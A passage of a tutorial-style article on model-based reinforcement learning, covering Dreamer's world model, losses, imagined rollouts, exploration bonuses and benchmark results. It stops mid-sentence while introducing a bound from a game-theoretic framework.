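# Training a policy and a world model together, and dividing exploration between them

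## What a policy and a forward model are, and why an agent learns both

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program to make a sequence of decisions. The program, or agent, acts on an environment, observes what happens, and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Many agents learn only how to act, but some also learn how the environment responds to their actions, and then practise on their own predictions. The best known of these are the Dreamer agents, which began with *Dream to Control* by Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019).

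### A robot and two corridors

Suppose a delivery robot starts each run at a charging station and has to reach a loading dock at the other end of a building. It can take the north corridor, which takes 17 steps, or the south corridor, which takes 15. The robot's *state* is its situation at a given step, which here is its position. An *action* is a move it can make, such as a step forward or a turn. The *reward* is 1 when it reaches the dock and 0 at every other step. One run from station to dock is an *episode*.

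Reward should count for more when it comes sooner. Researchers express this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward once more for every step of delay. The *discounted return* from time t is then

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example that fits the two corridors. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.99¹⁷ = 0.84 if it takes 17, so the south corridor is slightly better. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward would count, and the two corridors would have the same value from the charging station.

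A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. It is usually a neural network, also called the actor, that gives each action a probability. At the fork, for example, it might give north a probability of 0.9 and south 0.1. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Many agents also train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the return from a given state under the current policy. The correct estimate therefore depends on the policy. For a robot that always goes north, the correct value at the station is 0.84, even though a better route exists.

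A *forward model* predicts the next state from the current state and an action. For example, it predicts that turning south at the fork leads to the mouth of the south corridor. It does not represent which outcomes are desirable. Because the same action can have different results, the model usually produces a probability distribution over next states, written $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$.

A forward model and a reward predictor together make a *world model* in the narrow sense, which *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), traces to reinforcement learning. The survey also records a much looser use of the term that includes large video generators. Dreamer's world model has two more parts. One predicts whether the episode is about to end, in tasks where it can end early. The other is an encoder. A real robot needs one because it receives camera images rather than its position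 as a number, and a picture of a door may match a dozen doors in the building. The encoder combines each new image with what came before into a compact internal description, the *latent state*, which the policy, the critic and the forward model all use.

### Practice in the world and practice in the model

The direct way to improve a policy is trial and error. The robot tries a route, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Agents that learn this way, without a forward model, are called *model-free*, and they tend to need very many real steps. The corridor example suggests why. The robot gets no reward until it reaches the dock, so it learns something from its first success about the last step before the dock, but very little about the fork.

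In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton measured how much a forward model helps an agent learn a policy. His agents had to cross a maze of 6 by 9 squares, with a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. One agent learned from real steps only. Others learned a forward model as they went and took 10 or 100 hypothetical steps in it for every real one. Halfway through the second trip, the agent without a model had learned only the last step to the goal. The agent with 100 hypothetical steps already had a policy for a large part of the maze, and by the fourth trip it had generally found and was following the shortest path.

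The model in this experiment contained only facts the agent had already learned from real steps. It helped by letting the agent use each fact many times, so the value of the goal spread backwards along the route without the agent having to walk it again.

The same saving appears at a much larger scale. Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer on 20 simulated control tasks with images as input. Dreamer reached an average score of 823 after 5 million environment steps, while D4PG, the best model-free agent in the comparison, reached 786 after 100 million. PlaNet, which used a similar world model but searched for good actions at every step instead of learning a policy, scored 332 after 5 million steps. A good part of Dreamer's gain therefore seems to come from training a policy and a critic inside the model.

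Using a forward model saves the agent real interaction, which *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes as often costly, slow or unsafe in robotics and driving. A collision that happens only in a robot's predictions does no damage. Oh adds that knowledge of the dynamics remains useful when the task changes. If the building's managers move the loading dock, the corridors stay where they were, and only the reward changes.

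The drawback of training a policy inside a learned model is that the policy can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a learned imitation of a video game, where the score was the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. In early runs, the agent found a way of moving that kept the model's monsters from ever firing. With the model at its most deterministic setting, the agent survived an average of 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, where a random policy survived 210. Making the model's predictions more random made such exploits harder to find, and the best setting gave 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game. Ha and Schmidhuber attributed the failure to states far from the training data, where the model is wrong and nothing has corrected it, so the model's reliability depends on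 which data the agent has.

### What the agent stores, and where it has been

At each real step, the agent records the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It keeps these records in a *replay buffer* and draws batches from it for training. The world model learns to predict the recorded sequences, and the buffer also supplies starting points for the policy to practice in the world model. To produce an *imagined rollout*, Dreamer encodes a recorded moment into a latent state. The policy then picks an action, the world model predicts the next latent state and the reward, and these two steps repeat a fixed number of times. Because latent states are small compared with images, Dreamer can generate thousands of rollouts in parallel. Starting from recorded moments also helps keep predictions accurate, since they drift further from reality the longer a rollout runs from a situation the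 agent has really seen.

How often a given policy reaches each state and action in the real environment is its *visitation distribution*. It matters because it decides what the forward model is good at. Murphy writes the model's loss as

$$\ell(\hat{M}, \mu) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\left[ D_{KL}\big(M_{env}(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, \hat{M}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\right]$$

Here $M_{env}$ is the real environment, $\hat{M}$ is the learned model, and the term in brackets measures how far the model's predicted distribution is from the true one. The average is taken over μ, the visitation distribution, so an error contributes more to it in places the policy visits often, and nothing in places it never visits.

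Suppose the robot goes north in 95 episodes out of 100. The buffer then holds 1,615 steps from the north corridor and only 75, a little over 4%, from the south. A model that predicts very well in the north corridor and very poorly in the south one will still have a low average error. In a real agent the imbalance is usually less clear-cut, because the buffer also holds records from older policies that behaved differently.

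### Why the agent has to explore

A robot that always takes the best route it knows will never find out whether a better one exists. It sometimes has to take actions that look worse, in the hope of learning something. Textbooks call this the exploration-exploitation trade-off. The simplest way to explore is to take a random action now and then, but this works poorly when the discovery is many steps away. For example, if the robot randomly turns south, it glimpses the corridor, but the policy turns it back at the next step.

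A more deliberate method is an *exploration bonus*, which is extra reward the agent gives itself for reaching unfamiliar or informative states, on top of the *task reward* that defines its job. Sutton tried an early version on two mazes that closely resemble the two corridors. His bonus for an action grew with the square root of the time since the agent had last tried it. He also let the agent simulate untested actions in the model, so that the bonus for reaching a neglected area could raise the value of the states that led there. The agent could then plan a route to unfamiliar places instead of finding them by chance.

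In the first maze, he blocked the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. Two versions of the agent, one with the bonus and one without, found the new path after about 800 steps. A third agent, with a different learning rule, got almost no further reward. In the second maze, he left the known path open and added a shortcut after 3,000 steps. Only the agent with the bonus found it. The other agents had a path that still worked, and nothing they experienced showed that their model of the rest of the maze was out of date.

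Before the shortcut opened, the bonus also made the exploring agent collect reward at a slightly lower rate than it could have. Sutton notes that in a world that never changes, this agent would eventually fall behind the one without a bonus.

When an agent has a forward model, exploration can improve the policy, the model, or both. A trip down the south corridor may reveal a better route, which helps the policy, and it also produces records that correct the model. Murphy considers diverse data even more important for model-based agents than for others, because a policy trained in the model picks up the model's errors. Some exploration helps only the model. If the building also has a large basement with no way through to the dock, touring it would improve the model's overall accuracy but would not change the delivery time.

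### Uncertainty that data can remove

An agent that wants to visit places it cannot predict has to deal with two kinds of uncertainty. A robot that has never been to the end of the south corridor cannot predict what is there. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, and a few visits will remove it. The robot also cannot predict the next frame of static on a television in the lobby, but a thousand visits will not help, because the randomness belongs to the environment. This is *aleatoric uncertainty*. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) makes the same distinction: more data reduces epistemic uncertainty, but even an infinite amount would not remove aleatoric uncertainty.

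The television has become the field's standard example. If the bonus rewards prediction error, the robot stays in the lobby, because the static remains unpredictable and keeps earning the bonus. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, had already described this failure in his own earlier design, which rewarded an agent whenever its world model was wrong. He proposed rewarding the expected *improvement* of the model instead. The agent then gets no reward for static, which the model never gets better at predicting, or for a corridor the model already predicts perfectly. In a test world of 100 states, where some reactions were random and others fixed, the model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration.

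Schmidhuber also objected to bonuses that depend on elapsed time, like Sutton's. Static doesn't inflate such a bonus, but the bonus keeps sending the agent back to places where there is nothing left to learn.

It is easy to lose the distinction between error caused by noise and error the model can learn to reduce. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber suggested that flipping the sign of the model's training loss and using it as a reward could lead an agent to seek out unfamiliar places. This rewards both kinds of error, although the same passage also mentions rewards for improvement. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still warns that some exploration rewards mix the two kinds of uncertainty.

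*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) runs a test on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the right half shows noise. The experiment scores the world model only on the 450 cells in the left half. This seems right, since an average over the whole grid would include a large error that no exploration could reduce.

### From Dyna to Dreamer

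These ideas developed over about three decades. Sutton's Dyna architecture set the basic pattern at the start of the 1990s, with one learning process that alternates between real steps and steps in a learned model. It stored everything in tables, for worlds small enough to visit in full. Schmidhuber's 1991 controllers added rewarding the agent for improving its model. Ha and Schmidhuber applied the approach to images in 2018, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits them with the first version to work at scale from pixels. They trained an encoder, a forecaster and a small controller one after another, on 10,000 episodes of random play. The controller learned to dodge fireballs inside the forecaster, then comfortably passed the 750 steps that count as solving the real game. Dreamer, in 2019, trained the encoder and the forecaster jointly and kept adding new experience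 from its current policy. Its third version was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations, after 17 days of training. The fourth, in 2025, learned its world model from 2,500 hours of recorded human play.

The people who made recordings like these did much of the exploring for the agent. Most agents have no such recordings, and random play can replace them only for a short time. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that in harder environments an agent can reach some parts of the world only after it has learned how to get there, so the policy and the model have to improve in turns.

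This arrangement can get stuck. Murphy describes it as a game between two players. The policy maximises its return inside the model, and the model minimises its error on the states that the policy visits in reality. Suppose the robot always goes north, and the model predicts the north corridor perfectly but wrongly predicts that the south corridor is a dead end. The policy has no reason to go south, and the model has no errors to correct on the data from the north corridor, so the robot keeps taking the longer route. Murphy reports a proof that the policy at such a resting point is close to the best possible, but the size of the gap depends on how differently the best policy would perform in the model and in the real world. That difference is large here because the best policy goes south, where the model predicts a dead end.

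Exploration gets the robot out, but when a single agent trains both a policy and a model on data it gathers itself, the designer has to decide which of the two exploration should serve. The designer can reward the policy for looking for better routes to the dock, reward it for collecting whatever data the model lacks, including data from the basement, or have a separate policy collect that data.

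## The training loop in Dreamer, step by step

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues introduced DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) and published a revised account, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, in *Nature* (2025). The agent repeats one cycle throughout training. It acts and stores what happens, draws a batch of stored sequences, and updates the world model on them. It then generates imagined rollouts from the states in that batch and uses them to update the critic and the actor.

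### Acting and storing

At each real environment step, the encoder updates the latent state from the new image, the actor computes a probability for every action, and the agent samples an action from these probabilities. While acting, DreamerV3 uses its world model only to supply the latent state and does not search ahead in it.

The replay buffer holds 5 million steps, each with an image, action, reward and a flag for whether the episode continues. It also stores the latent state at each step, because training often starts in the middle of an episode and needs an initial memory. These states go out of date as the world model changes, so each training pass replaces them with fresh ones. By default, 16 copies of the environment run at once. Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*) skipped this stage because it learned from recorded data alone.

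### Drawing a batch

Each update uses 16 sequences of 64 consecutive steps, or 1,024 steps in all. Dreamer takes the newest sequences first and draws the rest uniformly at random from the buffer. Drawing some experience more often than others improved Dreamer, but Hafner and colleagues kept uniform sampling because it is easier to implement.

The *replay ratio* sets how much the agent trains for each step it collects. At a ratio of 32, it trains on 32 replayed steps for each new one, so with batches of 1,024 steps it makes one update per 32 steps collected. In Atari games the agent holds each action for four frames, so it makes one update per 128 frames, or about 1.5 million updates over a run of 200 million frames. The ratio is one of the few settings that differ between benchmarks. It ranges from 32 for Minecraft, where the agent can collect 100 million steps, to 1,024 for a set of small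 diagnostic tasks, where the agent makes one update for every step it collects.

A higher ratio makes training more data-efficient but takes more computing time. In tests on two environments, Hafner and colleagues found that performance rose predictably with the ratio, and that larger models scored higher and needed less interaction.

### The six components of the world model

DreamerV3's world model is a *recurrent state-space model*. Its latent state, $s_t = (h_t, z_t)$, has two parts. The first, $h_t$, is a memory that summarises the past, which lets a robot tell apart doors that look identical. The second, $z_t$, is a list of discrete codes that describes the present.

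| Component | Formula | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | $h_t = f_\phi(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ | The new memory, from the last latent state and action |
| Encoder | $z_t \sim q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$ | The codes for the present, from the memory and the image |
| Dynamics predictor | $\hat{z}_t \sim p_\phi(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$ | A guess at those codes without the image |
| Reward predictor | $\hat{r}_t \sim p_\phi(\hat{r}_t \mid s_t)$ | The reward |
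| Continue predictor | $\hat{c}_t \sim p_\phi(\hat{c}_t \mid s_t)$ | Whether the episode goes on (1) or ends (0) |
| Decoder | $\hat{x}_t \sim p_\phi(\hat{x}_t \mid s_t)$ | A reconstruction of the image |

Here $x_t$ is the image, $a_t$ is the action, and $\phi$ stands for all the world model's weights. The sign ~ means the value on the left is sampled from the distribution on the right, and a hat marks a prediction.

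The sequence model and the dynamics predictor together form the forward model. Given a latent state and an action, the sequence model computes the next memory and the dynamics predictor samples the next codes. The encoder also produces codes, but it uses the image to do so. Recorded sequences include the next image, so training can compare the encoder's codes with the predicted ones.

### The three losses

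The world model minimises a weighted sum over every step of the replayed sequences:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\Big[\sum_t \big(1 \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + 1 \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1 \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}\big)\Big]$$

The *prediction loss* measures how badly the latent state accounts for what the agent recorded at that step:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p_\phi(x_t \mid s_t) - \ln p_\phi(r_t \mid s_t) - \ln p_\phi(c_t \mid s_t)$$

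Each term is small when the model gives the recorded image, reward or continue flag a high probability. The image term forces the codes to carry information about the whole scene, including parts that don't matter for the task.

The *dynamics loss* and the *representation loss* both measure the distance between the encoder's distribution and the dynamics predictor's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1, \text{KL}[\text{sg}(q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)) \,\|\, p_\phi(z_t \mid h_t)]\big)$$
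$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\big(1, \text{KL}[q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, \text{sg}(p_\phi(z_t \mid h_t))]\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and sg is a *stop-gradient*, which lets a value enter a loss but prevents that loss from changing the network that produced the value. The dynamics loss therefore moves the predictor towards the encoder, so the forward model learns what actually came next, while the representation loss moves the encoder towards the predictor, so the codes become easier to predict.

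The weights make the first of these pulls ten times as strong as the second. If the pull on the encoder were too strong, the model could reach a low loss by giving every image the same codes, which would be perfectly predictable but useless. The max(1, ·) also helps prevent this. Once the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), the loss stays at 1 and its gradient is zero, so training concentrates on the prediction loss. Hafner and colleagues report that the small weight and this cut-off together let one setting work for both detailed 3D scenes and simple games where single pixels matter. Earlier versions needed a different weight for each.

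Rewards and sensor readings also vary greatly in size between tasks. DreamerV3 compresses sensor readings with $\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1)$, which turns 1,000 into 6.9 but leaves 0.1 almost unchanged at 0.095. For rewards, the network assigns probabilities to a fixed set of exponentially spaced values and predicts their weighted average. The size of a reward then doesn't affect the size of the gradient.

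### Imagined rollouts

The rollouts start from the latent states that the world model has just computed for the batch. After each action by the actor, the sequence model updates the memory, the dynamics predictor samples the next codes, and the reward and continue predictors output $r_t$ and $c_t$. The rollouts use neither images nor the decoder.

The table of settings in the 2023 paper gives a rollout length of 15 steps. The text of both papers gives a horizon of 16, which is consistent if that number includes the starting state. If every state in the batch starts a rollout, one update covers 15,360 imagined steps.

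These steps take a lot of computing time. When the world model trains on a recorded sequence, all the actions are already known, so some architectures can process the whole sequence in parallel. In a rollout, the next action depends on a state that the model has not yet produced, so the steps must be computed one at a time. Krinner, Aljalbout and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models*, where they trained a Dreamer-style agent to race a drone. They tried rollouts of 5, 10 and 15 steps and chose 10 as a good balance between data efficiency and computing time.

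### The critic and the λ-return

DreamerV3 uses a discount factor of γ = 0.997, so rewards several hundred steps away still count. If a task gave the same reward at every step, the first 15 steps would contain less than 5% of the discounted return, and the critic would have to estimate the rest.

To train the critic, Dreamer combines imagined rewards with the critic's own estimates in a *λ-return*, which it computes backwards from the end of the rollout:

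$$R_t^\lambda = r_t + \gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda R_{t+1}^\lambda\big), \qquad R_T^\lambda = v_T$$

Here $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $c_t$ the continue flag, $v_{t+1}$ the critic's value for the next state, and $T$ the last state of the rollout. The parameter λ sets how much the target relies on the rollout. With λ = 0, the target is one predicted reward plus the critic's value for the next state. With λ = 1, it is every predicted reward plus the critic's value for the last state only. Dreamer uses 0.95. The formula follows the DreamerV2 paper and is the standard form, because the term after γ has to describe what comes after the reward. The DreamerV3 papers print $v_t$ instead of $v_{t+1}$.

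Suppose the delivery robot can pick up a parcel on its way to the dock, for a reward of 1. A three-step rollout contains the pick-up at its second step and stops before the dock. The rewards are 0, 1 and 0, every continue flag is 1, and the critic's values for the next three states are $v_2 = 1.50$, $v_3 = 0.70$ and $v_4 = 0.80$. Then

$$R_4 = 0.80$$
$$R_3 = 0 + 0.997\,(0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.80) = 0.7976$$
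$$R_2 = 1 + 0.997\,(0.05 \times 0.70 + 0.95 \times 0.7976) = 1.7903$$
$$R_1 = 0 + 0.997\,(0.05 \times 1.50 + 0.95 \times 1.7903) = 1.7705$$

The rollout ends before the dock, so the dock's reward affects the returns only through $v_4$. If the model had predicted that the episode ended with the pick-up, $c_2$ would be 0, $R_2$ would be 1, and $R_1$ would fall to 1.02.

The critic then learns to predict these returns. Like the reward predictor, it outputs probabilities over bins. It minimises $-\ln p_\psi(R_t^\lambda \mid s_t)$ summed over the rollout, where ψ are the critic's parameters. When a return falls between two bins, the target probability is split between them. With bins at 1 and 2, for example, a return of 1.77 would put 0.23 on the first and 0.77 on the second.

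The critic's training targets include its own estimates, so its errors can reinforce themselves. Dreamer limits this by also training the critic to match the outputs of a copy whose weights are a slowly moving average of the critic's past weights. At the start of training, a randomly initialised critic and reward predictor can produce large imaginary rewards, so Dreamer initialises the output weights of both to zero.

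### The actor and its entropy bonus

The actor's loss uses the same returns:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \Big[\text{sg}\Big(\frac{R_t^\lambda - v_t}{\max(1, S)}\Big) \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \eta\, \text{H}[\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)]\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the actor, with weights θ, gave to the action it took. The difference $R_t^\lambda - v_t$, called the *advantage*, measures how much better the rollout went than the critic predicted. If the critic's value for the robot's first state is 1.40, the advantage in the example is 0.37, and training makes that first action more likely. When the advantage is negative, training makes the action less likely.

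The scale $S$ is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns in the batch, smoothed over time. Dividing by it keeps large returns within a range of about 1. In a game where returns span 20 points, an advantage of 0.37 would shrink to 0.019. Small returns are not scaled up, because that would mostly amplify noise when rewards are rare.

The last term is the default exploration method. H is the *entropy* of the policy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. Its weight η is 3 × 10⁻⁴ on every task. When the rollouts contain no reward and the critic expects none, the advantages are close to zero, and the entropy term pushes the actor towards random actions.

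This entropy bonus has little effect once returns differ. For a single choice between two actions, the policy that best balances return and entropy makes the better action $e^{\Delta/\eta}$ times as likely as the other, where Δ is the difference in scaled return. A difference of 0.001 gives odds of 28 to 1, and 0.003 gives about 22,000 to 1. The actor still tries both actions because its distribution over discrete actions always includes 1% uniform randomness, which gives each of the two a probability of at least 0.5%.

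In the two-corridor building, a robot whose model wrongly shows the south corridor as a dead end would turn south about once in 200 visits to the fork. The entropy bonus rewards variety in the choice of action, regardless of whether the resulting state is unfamiliar.

### What "jointly" means here

Dreamer trains its forward model only on real sequences from the replay buffer. Imagined steps could not correct the model, since they contain only its own predictions. The actor learns only from imagined rollouts, and the critic learns mainly from them.

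DreamerV3 also trains the critic on the replayed sequences, with a loss weight of 0.3 against 1 for the imagined ones, to improve its value estimates where rewards are hard to predict. This second loss combines the recorded rewards with returns from the imagined rollouts that start at the replayed states.

The world model, critic and actor therefore learn "jointly" in that they train concurrently, usually on the same batch, but with separate objectives. PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, a guide to the version in its reinforcement learning library, explains that after updating the world model, the program detaches the latent states from the network that produced them, which works like a stop-gradient, and starts the rollouts from them. This prevents the actor's loss from changing the encoder in ways that make the actor's task look easier.

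The code can obscure this separation. In both PyTorch's version and the current official Dreamer code, one optimiser adjusts the weights of all three parts together. The critic's loss on replayed sequences can also change the encoder and the forward model, if the program lets its gradients through to them. The actor's loss does not reach them, so the actor influences the forward model only through the data it collects.

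### Two ways to compute the actor's gradient

Training the actor requires calculating how a change in its weights would change the return. The first Dreamer did this by differentiating through the world model. If the robot's action is a steering angle, the program can calculate how a slightly larger angle changes the next latent state, how that changes later states, and how those change the predicted rewards and values. It then uses the chain rule to relate these changes to the actor's weights. Sampling an action would normally prevent this differentiation, so Hafner and colleagues used *reparameterisation*, which writes a random action as a mean plus a width times noise drawn in advance. The action then has ordinary derivatives with respect to the mean and the width.

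DreamerV3 uses the *Reinforce* estimator, which is the advantage times the log-probability in the loss above. This estimator requires only the outcome of the rollout.

Individual Reinforce estimates are noisy but unbiased, meaning that their average over many rollouts is the true gradient of the return inside the model. Gradients through the dynamics are less noisy, but they depend on the model's slopes as well as its predictions. A model can predict states well and still misjudge how they respond to a small change in the action. Discrete codes and actions have no true slope, so the program has to approximate one, which introduces bias.

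DreamerV2, introduced in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner et al., 2020), could train the policy on a mix of two gradients, with a weight of ρ on Reinforce and 1 − ρ on the dynamics gradient. Pure Reinforce worked substantially better on Atari, where actions are discrete, but substantially worse than the pure dynamics gradient on continuous control. DreamerV3 uses Reinforce for both, which suits an agent meant to run on many kinds of tasks with the same settings.

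Differentiating through the dynamics is still used for continuous actions. PyTorch's version switches to it automatically for suitable continuous policies. Krinner and colleagues also chose it for their racing drone, arguing that it reduces variance when the dynamics are smooth. Their agent flew a difficult real track in 4.87 seconds, against 4.92 for DreamerV3, and both completed every attempt. This shows that the method works on a real drone. It doesn't show which gradient is better, because they also replaced DreamerV3's recurrent sequence model with one that trains up to ten times faster.

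### The same loop with a transformer

Other agents keep the loop and change the world model. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) introduces IRIS, an agent that turns each image into a short string of tokens. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, predicts the tokens of the next image, the reward and whether the episode ends. The actor learns from these predictions, but it receives reconstructed images, whereas Dreamer's actor receives latent states. After 100,000 actions per game, about two hours of play, IRIS reached a mean score of 1.046 on 26 Atari games, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's score.

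IRIS did badly at games where progress depends on a rare event. To leave the first level of *Frostbite*, a player has to build an igloo and then walk back to it, which rarely happens by chance. Micheli and colleagues call this a "double exploration problem". The agent first has to reach the second level in the real game so that the world model can learn it. The actor then has to reach that level again in imagination before it can learn to play there. In *Krull*, where the levels change more often, the model learned them all and IRIS scored very well. Any agent that trains its actor purely in imagination can have the same problem.

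### What the loop achieved

The 2023 paper compares DreamerV3 with PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm, and with stronger specialised agents:

| Benchmark and measure | Environment steps | DreamerV3 | Specialised agent | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, 57 games, median % of human score | 200 million | 830 | 693 (MuZero) | 180 |
| Atari 100k, 26 games, mean % of human score | 400,000 | 125 | 105 (IRIS) | 11 |
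| ProcGen, 16 games with random levels, normalised mean | 50 million | 66.0 | 64.9 (PPG) | 42.8 |
| DMLab, 30 3D tasks, mean % of human score, capped | 100 million | 71.4 | 66.3 (IMPALA, 1 billion steps) | 35.9 |
| Robot control from sensor readings, 18 tasks, mean | 500,000 | 754 | 733 (D4PG) | 215 |
| Robot control from images, 20 tasks, mean | 1 million | 786 | 705 (DrQ-v2) | 206 |
| BSuite, 23 diagnostic tasks, mean % | varies | 66 | 60 (Boot DQN) | 49 |
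| Minecraft, milestones per episode, out of 12 | 100 million | 9.1 | 7.1 (IMPALA) | 5.1 |

The means for the two control suites are averages of the individual task scores, because the paper's summary rows swap the labels "mean" and "median". Some of the leads are narrow, and the ProcGen result comes from a single training run. On Atari 100k, the EfficientZero agent scored 190%, but the comparison is uneven because it searched ahead before each move and reset games early. The breadth of the results is more impressive than any single score, because the specialised agents were tuned for their own benchmarks.

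Hafner and colleagues removed the stabilising techniques one at a time on 14 tasks to see which mattered. Changing the world model's KL losses hurt performance most, followed by removing the return scaling and then the bins for rewards and returns. Each technique was critical on some tasks and made no difference on others.

Minecraft is the best evidence for Dreamer's default exploration. All ten training runs found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about nine days on one graphics processor, and none of the other agents found any. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues report on their project page for *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* that the first diamond came at 30 million steps, or 17 days of playing time. Even at the end of training, the agents obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes.

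Two features of the task also made exploration easier. The game gave a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones along the way, such as the first log and the first stone pickaxe, so the actor never had to find the whole sequence without feedback. The researchers also made blocks break faster. In the ordinary game, breaking a block can require holding one button for hundreds of steps, and a policy that chooses randomly among 25 actions has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰ of holding it for 400 steps.

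Without such help, DreamerV3 failed BSuite's Deep Sea task, a grid where only one exact sequence of moves reaches the reward. It scored 0.00, the same as random play, and 0.01 in the exploration category overall. Boot DQN, a model-free agent that explores by keeping several value estimates and following one at a time, scored 1.00 and 0.68. DreamerV3 had the higher average across the whole suite. It made a full update after every real step, but more training on the same data could not reveal a reward that its actor had never reached.

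## What passes between the model and the policy

DreamerV3's failure at Deep Sea reflects how little its world model and actor exchange. The world model gives the actor latent states to train on, along with predicted rewards and continue flags. The actor's actions in the real environment determine what enters the replay buffer, which is the world model's training data. If the actor never reaches a reward, that reward is therefore missing from the imagined rollouts too.

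These channels work at different speeds. A better world model changes the rollouts in the next update. A changed actor affects the world model only after the agent has behaved differently in the real environment, and the new records then share the buffer with millions of older ones. The actor's loss also has no term for the model's accuracy in the states the actor visits, and the world model's loss has no term for the return.

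### Why the return does not adjust the forward model

A loss that favoured high returns would train the forward model to make false predictions. The delivery robot's model could raise the return most easily by predicting that the first step out of the charging station ends at the loading dock. Dreamer therefore trains its forward model only to predict recorded experience. The drawback is *objective mismatch*, which means that training for accurate prediction doesn't always produce the model that leads to the best policy.

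The first Dreamer did pass the return's gradient through the forward model, but only to update the actor.

### Which gradients reach the latent state

The actor, the critic and the forward model all use the latent state, so a loss meant for one of them can affect the others if its gradient reaches the encoder. The Dreamer versions differ in which gradients they let through:

| Agent | Reward prediction | Value prediction | Actor's loss |
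|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2 | Yes | No | No |
| DreamerV3 | Yes | Yes, on replayed sequences | No |
| Dreamer 4, while practising in the model | No | No | No |

DreamerV2 holds the world model fixed while the actor and critic learn. To test what shapes the model's latent state, Hafner and colleagues blocked either the reward gradients or the image gradients on 55 Atari games. Without reward gradients, scores fell on 22 games, rose on 15 and stayed within 5% on 18. Without image gradients, scores fell on 51 games. The average score, measured as a fraction of the human world record and capped at 1 for each game, fell from 0.25 to 0.24 without reward gradients and to 0.01 without image gradients.

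MuZero, by contrast, learns its model from task signals such as reward and value, and never reconstructs images. This may help when the important object is tiny. DreamerV2 fell behind model-free agents at *Video Pinball*, and Hafner and colleagues suspect that the reconstruction loss provided little training signal for representing the ball, which occupies a single pixel.

Hafner and colleagues ran a similar test with DreamerV3 on 14 tasks, blocking reward and value gradients together. Value gradients would only need blocking if they normally got through, so the critic's loss on replayed sequences presumably shapes DreamerV3's latent state. Performance still depended mostly on reconstruction, so the task has only a weak effect even where the design lets it shape the latent state directly.

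### A game between two players

The two-player game that Murphy describes comes from Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*. They write it as

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \hat{M}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{\hat{M}} \ell(\hat{M}, \mu^{\pi}_{env})$$

Here $J(\pi, \hat{M})$ is the expected return of policy π inside the learned model, and ℓ is the model loss from the first section, averaged over the policy's visitation distribution $\mu^{\pi}_{env}$. Each player adjusts only its own network, but its result depends on both. To keep the analysis simple, Rajeswaran and colleagues assume the reward function is known, so the model only has to learn the dynamics.

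They first consider a model that is accurate everywhere. If its error is small for every state and action, every policy earns nearly the same return in the model as in reality, so the best policy in the model is also close to the best in reality. Training such a model takes data from every part of the environment, which is often impossible to collect, and some of that data would be useless. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't need accurate predictions of all the ways it could tumble in a crash. The game therefore requires the model to be accurate only in the states the policy visits.

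Suppose the two players reach a resting point. The model's error on the current policy's states is at most $\epsilon_M$ at every time step, and no other policy beats the current one inside the model by more than $\epsilon_\pi$. If π* is the best policy in the real environment $M_{env}$, then

$$J(\pi^*, M_{env}) - J(\pi, M_{env}) \le \epsilon_\pi + \frac{2\gamma R_{max}\sqrt{\epsilon_M}}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{2R_{max}}{1-\gamma}\, D_{TV}\big(\mu^{\pi^*}_{env}, \mu^{\pi^*}_{\hat{M}}\big)$$

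The left side is the return the agent loses by using its current policy, and $R_{max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step. The right side has three terms:

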